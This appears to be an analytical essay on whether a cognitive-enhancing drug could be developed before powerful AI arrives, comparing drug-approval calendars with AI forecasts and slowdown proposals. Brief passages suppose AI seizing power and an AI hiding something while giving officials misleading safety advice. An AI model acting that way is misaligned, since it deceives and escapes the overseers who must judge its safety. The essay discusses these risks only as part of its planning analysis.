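In June 2025 the FDA launched vouchers that entitle companies to a very fast review. FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* gives a target of one to two months, compared with six or more under the agency's other priority schemes. Under the program, the FDA has approved two cancer drugs 44 and 55 days after their makers applied. A two-month review would cut 16 months from the baseline calendar.

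The voucher programme may not last. In November Reuters reported, citing six unnamed sources, that the FDA had shelved it, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, but it had issued no new vouchers since Makary left in May. The FDA says the programme is continuing.

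One of the affected drugs is psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, which Compass Pathways has applied to sell for depression that other treatments haven't helped. Its application includes two Phase 3 trials and an earlier study, with more than 1,000 participants in total. Without the voucher, the review may take the standard 10 to 12 months, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026). Even after approval, the company can't sell the drug until the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states loosen their controls on it. An enhancer that people might abuse, as they do some stimulants, could also need a decision from drug-control officials.

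The voucher scheme's five priorities are health crises, breakthrough therapies, unmet medical needs, domestic manufacturing and affordability, and none of them clearly covers better reasoning in healthy people. A future government could add another priority, but a company that starts work now won't apply for approval for several years and can't know what the rules will be. The FDA's leadership is also unsettled. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the White House withdrew its nominee in November and that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

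### Using a drug without approval

Some people will take drugs to think better before regulators approve them for that use. In many countries, doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved purpose, which is called off-label prescribing. A company could develop a drug for narcolepsy, for example, and doctors could then prescribe it to healthy people who want to think better. This would avoid a second set of trials, but the company would still have to complete the narcolepsy trials.

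Testing a drug that is already on sale saves much more time. Suppose an AI searched medical records and found that patients on an old blood-pressure drug reasoned unusually well. Researchers could check this in a two-month trial, and doctors could prescribe the drug as soon as they saw the result. Years of use would already have revealed many of its side effects. This would be the fastest route to an enhancer, though the modest effects of existing stimulants give little reason to expect a large gain from an old drug.

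Off-label use produces little knowledge. Doctors don't usually give half their patients a placebo, so they can't tell whether the drug is helping. They may also choose a dose that suits patients but is wrong for healthy people. Once a company earns money from off-label use, it has less reason to pay for a trial that might show no benefit.

A few places allow sales before approval. In 2025 Montana passed a law that lets licensed clinics offer drugs that have completed only Phase 1 trials, and customers don't have to be seriously ill. Federal restrictions still apply, so a company may be reluctant to supply the clinics. In Próspera, a special economic zone in Honduras, a company has sold an experimental gene therapy to healthy customers.

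Selling a drug straight after Phase 1 would cut 7 years from the baseline calendar. But at Chancellor's success rates, only about one in seven drugs that pass Phase 1 is eventually approved. Customers would therefore mostly be paying for drugs that later trials would have rejected, and without a placebo group they might never find that out.

People who experiment on themselves can skip even Phase 1, and they can learn something useful if they are careful. Someone else would prepare identical capsules of drug and placebo, and the person would take one each day without knowing which, then do a reasoning test. If scores on different days have a correlation of 0.8, a person's score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 6.7 IQ points. Detecting a 3-point gain would then take about 79 days on each, or a little over five months in total. The result would apply only to that person,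 who would learn almost nothing about rare or delayed harm. If the molecule were new, nobody would know what dose was safe.

Joining a trial is a better way to get a drug early. Regulators want about 1,500 people to take a drug intended for long-term use before they approve it, and companies often offer the drug to the placebo group once the main comparison is over. Hundreds of people could therefore use an enhancer a year or more before it went on sale, without weakening the trial's evidence. They would have to meet the trial's entry rules, and about half might start on a placebo.

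### Three calendars

The table gives three possible timelines, in years, for developing a new enhancer. Each starts once a company has a target and ends when the FDA approves the drug.

| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule and first animal tests | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Time lost on a failed candidate | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Phase 1 and Phase 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Phase 3 and preparing the application | 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
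| Regulatory review | 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 3.2 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 12.5 |

In the **fast** scenario, the drug is a pill that works within hours and has an effect of about 1 SD. AI finds the molecule in six months, and the company spends another six on manufacturing and short animal studies. A six-month trial in Australia then checks the drug's safety and tests volunteers' reasoning at the same time. In the first three months of the main trial, the company enrols the 100 people who will take the drug for a year. It enrols the other volunteers during that year, then needs three more months to analyse the results and apply for approval. The longer animal studies run at the same time as the human trials, regulators don't require the two-year rat study, and the FDA completes its review in two months.

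In the **middle** case, the effect is about 0.5 SD. AI halves the time before human trials, much as it seems to have done for rentosertib. The company tests several molecules at once, so a failure doesn't hold up the rest. Regulators accept the usual safety numbers, and the company runs any second large trial at the same time as the first. The rat study overlaps with the human trials, and the review takes the standard one year.

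In the **slow** scenario, the enhancer's effect is about 0.2 SD, and AI shortens the work before human trials by only one year. The company tests one candidate at a time, and the first fails at the end of Phase 2. Because the benefit is small and the users are healthy, regulators ask for an extra year of safety data on the second. Trials and review otherwise take as long as they do now. This timeline is longer than the baseline because the baseline assumes the first candidate succeeds.

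The fast calendar is almost four times as quick as the baseline, but its human testing and review still take 2.2 years, more than twice Amodei's figure. Getting down to one year would require regulators to approve the drug before anyone had taken it for a year. European rules allow this in principle, but a standard European review alone usually takes about a year.

Some of the fast calendar's assumptions matter less than others. A standard review would add about ten months. A molecule that didn't improve reasoning would fail in the six-month trial. Three failures in a row would therefore add 18 months if the next molecule was always ready, and the total would still be under five years. If regulators demanded the full rat study, approval would come about four years after the start, even if the company began the study as soon as it had a molecule to test.

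The large effect is much harder to replace. Researchers could detect a gain of 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points, almost as quickly, but regulators would have less reason to accept a short safety record for so small a benefit. The middle calendar is therefore a better guide for planning, though it still requires an effect more than twice the average for methylphenidate. All three calendars assume that researchers have already found the right target. If finding it took ten years of basic research, even the fast calendar would take 13 years.

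## Could an enhancer arrive before it stops mattering?

A company that had a target and began work in January 2027 would have an approved enhancer by March 2030 on the fast calendar, mid-2034 on the middle one and mid-2043 on the slow one. Whether any of these dates is soon enough depends on when AI outperforms the people who would take the drug and how long those people keep making the important decisions. Published AI forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different things.

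### What the AI forecasts predict

The earliest dates come from a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In April its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave median dates for an "automated coder" of mid-2028 from Daniel Kokotajlo and mid-2030 from Eli Lifland. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, a much harder milestone and the closest of the group's milestones to Amodei's powerful AI.

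In August the AI Futures Project described a simple way to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading AI companies already worked twice as fast with AI as without it. He assumed that the gain (the speed multiple minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiple of 20. The gain would then take about 21 months to grow from 1 to 19, which puts the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

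The starting speed is disputed. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, found a speed of 1.04 to 1.2 in a study of programmers, though it thinks the result is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put their own speed at about 4. On Kokotajlo's other assumptions, raising the starting speed from 1.2 to 4 moves the date by less than two years, from May 2029 to September 2027.

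The group's newest forecast is earlier still. METR has estimated that Anthropic's AI progress is about twice as fast as it used to be, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, but the date they now give for it is earlier than the one they gave for the coder in their April forecast. They published in a hurry and warn that their model may contain errors. They also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI progress by much.

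OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (September 2026). This is a company's target, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast. The target is also for AI research, and a system that can improve AI models may still lack the knowledge of the brain needed to find a drug target.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when AI will have more general abilities. In July 2026, they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second must pass harder tests, which include having a robot assemble a model car.

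The latest date, 2050, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). It is the median expert's forecast for when AI will be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. The experts considered that about 80% likely, so the two answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. However, the institute says recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

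### The drug calendars against the AI dates

The table compares programmes that start in January 2027 with three AI dates, each set at 1 January of its year. The 2028 date represents the early forecasts. Semafor reported that in January 2026 Amodei also thought powerful AI could be two years away. The 2032 date represents Metaculus's forecast for general AI, and the 2050 date represents the forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts.

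| Length of programme | Enhancer approved | AI in 2028 | AI in 2032 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | January 2029 | 1 year late | 3 years early | 21 years early |
| 3.2 years (fast calendar) | March 2030 | 2.2 years late | 1.8 years early | 19.8 years early |
| 5 years | January 2032 | 4 years late | same time | 18 years early |
| 7.5 years (middle calendar) | mid-2034 | 6.5 years late | 2.5 years late | 15.5 years early |
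| 10 years | January 2037 | 9 years late | 5 years late | 13 years early |
| 16.5 years (slow calendar) | mid-2043 | 15.5 years late | 11.5 years late | 6.5 years early |

A new drug is very unlikely to be ready within two years, because human testing and review alone take 2.2 years on the fast calendar. An existing drug that turned out to improve reasoning could be ready that quickly, since doctors can already prescribe it.

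If AI arrives in 2028, every programme in the table is too late. The November forecast leaves enhancers even less time, because AI could take over AI research before the first volunteer took a new pill in January 2028. If AI arrives in 2032, a new drug would have to stay close to the fast calendar to be ready in time. If AI arrives in 2050, even a developer whose first candidate failed would have more than six years to spare.

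### The problem of order

The table treats the arrival dates of the enhancer and powerful AI as independent, but the enhancer's date depends on the AI's if researchers can't find the enhancer without it. If they need *L* years to find and test the enhancer once powerful AI exists, it arrives *L* years after powerful AI, whether that AI comes in 2028 or 2050.

On Amodei's forecast, *L* could be up to five or ten years, so an AI built in 2050 might not deliver the enhancer until 2060. Even if the AI identified the right target on its first day, the enhancer would still take another 3.2 years on the fast calendar. So a forecaster who expects AI to arrive late can't assume that an enhancer will arrive first.

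Delaying powerful AI doesn't solve the problem either, because it delays the enhancer by the same amount. A delay helps only if less capable AI can do the research in the meantime, or if the delay comes after powerful AI exists but before people have made the main decisions about controlling it.

### Could weaker AI do enough?

AI already seems to have shortened the work before human trials of rentosertib, the lung drug, by two years or more, so some of the speedup doesn't need powerful AI. An enhancer's developer could also use better models each year, but would have to find the molecule early enough to leave time for human testing.

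To be approved by January 2032, a drug on the fast calendar must enter human trials by about October 2029. A developer starting in January 2027 therefore has less than three years to find a target, design a molecule and finish the first animal tests. The fast calendar also depends on the drug having an effect of about 1 SD. A drug on the middle calendar spends 5.5 years in trials and review, so it would have had to enter trials by mid-2026.

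Finding the target is the hardest part. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times. If brain research sped up as much, ten years of basic research would take about six, and an enhancer on the fast calendar would arrive in early 2036, about four years too late for AI in 2032.

Even this speedup may be too much to expect, because AI researchers rarely have to wait for experiments on animals or people. If AI speeds up their work more than it speeds up brain research, better models will hasten powerful AI more than they hasten the enhancer.

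Weaker AI has its best chance with problems that need painstaking searching more than new experiments. For example, it could comb medical records for an old drug that improves reasoning, which would avoid most of the safety testing and the need to find a drug target.

### Decisions that come after powerful AI

An enhancer that arrived after powerful AI could still influence decisions that people had not yet made. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect a century of progress in a decade, as Amodei does. They discuss the challenges this would bring, including AI seizing power, highly destructive technologies, small groups gaining too much power, and value lock-in, where one set of values becomes very hard to change.

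These challenges may not all become urgent at the same time. Before developers give an AI the means to seize power, they have to make sure it won't, and they may have only months after building it to do so. Governments might argue for years about how to divide the wealth AI creates or which decisions to leave to people. If powerful AI arrived in 2028 and such arguments lasted until 2038, an enhancer approved in 2033 would have five years to help.

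But early decisions could settle many of the later ones. If a company gained overwhelming power in 2029, governments might have little left to decide in 2033. An enhancer that arrived after the first decisions would be most useful if people had kept those decisions reversible.

The period might also be shorter than a decade. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead thought that getting from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything would be quite unlikely to take five years or more if AI also sped up chip research. A drug on the middle calendar would take 7.5 years, so a company that began work when the automated coder arrived would probably finish too late. A drug on the fast calendar could arrive in time, but only if the company already had a target.

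People would also have a different role by then. If AI could reason better than any person, voters and officials would still have to decide what they wanted and whether to trust its advice. An enhancer might help an official follow a difficult explanation, but asking the AI for a simpler one might help as much if the official could trust it not to leave out anything important.

### How much time would a slowdown add?

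*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use the time to make AI safer. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the risks of powerful models from the weak ones they had then. He plans for researchers to study today's models, which they can do without first becoming smarter.

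In the best cases, a two-year delay in AI would almost give an enhancer enough time. If AI were delayed from January 2028 to January 2030, a drug on the fast calendar would be about two months late instead of more than two years late. If AI were delayed from 2032 to 2034, a drug on the middle calendar would be six months late. But both calculations assume that the company has a good target in January 2027, and no such target is known. They also allow no time for people to start using the drug.

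The specific measures Amodei has proposed since then would add less time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and suggests laws that would limit its speed. One idea is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day period.

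In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses his group's model to estimate the effect of these measures. The longer waiting period would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks respectively, if companies kept to it throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks would postpone dangerous abilities by only 2 or 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The figures are uncertain medians, but all are short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug. On the fast calendar, a single molecule that fails its first human trial adds six months, which is longer than the waiting period would delay either kind of AI.

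Lifland thinks making superhuman AI safe will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts the United States could slow down for long enough alone, because its lead over China is much shorter than the time he wants.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes such a deal in a scenario called Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. The US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). With a deadline of January 2040, drugs on the fast and middle calendars would arrive in time, but one on the slow calendar would be three and a half years late.

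Plan A could also help with the problem of order, because companies would keep slowly building better AI during the decade. Researchers could spend several years searching for enhancers with much better AI than today's, while people still controlled what came next. A complete halt in 2027 would leave them with today's models, unless governments exempted AI for biology, as Yudkowsky proposed. An enhancer developer would therefore gain more from a slowdown late in the AI transition than from an equally long halt now, as long as the later slowdown happened.

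No government has agreed to a years-long AI slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal but President Trump rejected it. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Since then, the United States has set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, and the White House has published an accord with AI companies that supports independent evaluators. These steps might help the countries negotiate a slowdown, but neither gives enhancer developers more time.

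### From approval to use

An approved enhancer makes no difference until people take it, but production should not cause a long delay. A few thousand AI researchers and officials would not need much. If 5,000 people took one pill a day, they would use about 1.8 million pills a year. The company would already have made enough for the roughly 1,500 people in its safety tests.

Persuading people to take it could be slower. Cautious people, whose judgement may matter most, might want several years of safety data. Some employers could forbid the drug, while others might pressure staff to use it. A year from approval to regular use is a reasonable guess for a pill that works within hours. A treatment that made the brain more plastic would take longer, because its users would then have to train.

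Some staff at AI laboratories and government offices could take the drug before approval by volunteering for a clinical trial. On the fast calendar, the main trial begins in mid-2028, almost two years before approval. The trial would also need other volunteers, to show how the drug affects people in general. Staff would have to be free to refuse, which is hard to guarantee when their employer supports the trial.

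### A small gain beside the help of AI

By then, the people taking the enhancer would also have much better AI to help them. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these ratings, people still supervise the work, and Claude's share of the progress may differ from the share of work it leads. But even if Claude actually led half as much of the work, its share would have grown very quickly.

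Nobody has measured how much more a researcher achieves after gaining 3 IQ points, which is about the average effect of methylphenidate. Suppose that gain made people 3% faster. If Anthropic's staff led the 74% of the work that Claude doesn't, and all of them took the drug, the company would work about 2% faster. The benefit would shrink as Claude took on more of the work.

By Kokotajlo's August figures, better AI alone makes programmers another 3% faster in about 13 days. A pill that made them 10% faster would match only about six weeks of improvement in AI. These figures are for programming, where AI helps most, so a pill might compare better in work that AI does badly.

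Speed is also the wrong measure for some decisions. An official may have to judge whether an AI is safe to release, and an AI that was hiding something could give misleading advice on that question. A smarter official would rely less on that advice. This is the best argument for a modest enhancer, because the enhancer would help whether or not the AI was trustworthy.

A gain of 3 points would still be a weak defence. If 5,000 people each became 3% more productive, that would equal about 150 extra staff, whom governments and companies could hire without waiting for a drug trial. Hiring doesn't help when one person has to make the final decision, but that person could get a similar benefit from more sleep or better advisers. Existing stimulants might worsen that person's decisions, if the results of Bowman and colleagues hold up.

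A gain of 1 SD would be different. It would take someone from an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches, to 145, which about one in 740 reaches. A team with this gain might find a flaw in a safety plan that they would otherwise have missed, and ordinary hiring could not give a head of government the same ability. People with this gain would still fall far short of the people beyond Einstein's level whom Yudkowsky and Soares want to work on alignment.

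### When an enhancer would still matter

The next table adds the steps that the drug calendars leave out. It assumes that researchers begin looking for a target in January 2027 and find one in two years, which is optimistic, and that people start using the drug a year after approval. The last three columns show how many extra years would have to come from a slowdown or from decisions being made after AI arrives. The bottom row assumes that powerful AI finds the target on the day it arrives.

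| Calendar | Effect size | In use by | AI in 2028 | AI in 2032 | AI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 SD | early 2033 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.5 SD | mid-2037 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.2 SD | mid-2046 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Fast, with powerful AI needed to find the target | 1 SD | 4.2 years after the AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

If powerful AI arrives in 2028, the one- or two-year slowdown Amodei asks for would be too short for any of these drugs to arrive in time. A ten-year slowdown would be long enough for a strong drug and, with only six months to spare, for one of medium strength. If powerful AI arrives in 2032, a two-year slowdown would let a strong drug arrive in time, but a medium one would still need a much longer slowdown. If it arrives in 2050, all three drugs would already be in use without any slowdown, unless researchers needed powerful AI to find them.

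The value of a slowdown therefore depends on how likely each date is. Suppose the chances are 50% for 2028, 30% for 2032 and 20% for 2050. If researchers can find the target without powerful AI, a drug on the fast calendar has a 20% chance of arriving in time with no slowdown, 50% with two extra years and 100% with ten. On the middle calendar, the chances are 20%, 20% and 100%. These figures cover only timing, and the drug would still have to work.

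Even an enhancer in use before the deadline may come too late. An enhanced official could make a better decision the same week, but researchers would need years to turn better reasoning into a solution to alignment. If that took ten years, a strong drug in use by early 2033 would help with alignment only if people delayed dangerous AI until 2043. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2032, that would be a delay of about 11 years.

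Only an old drug that doctors can already prescribe has a realistic chance of wide use as an enhancer before AI arrives in 2028. But a gain of 2 or 3 points would add little to what researchers and officials already get from AI.
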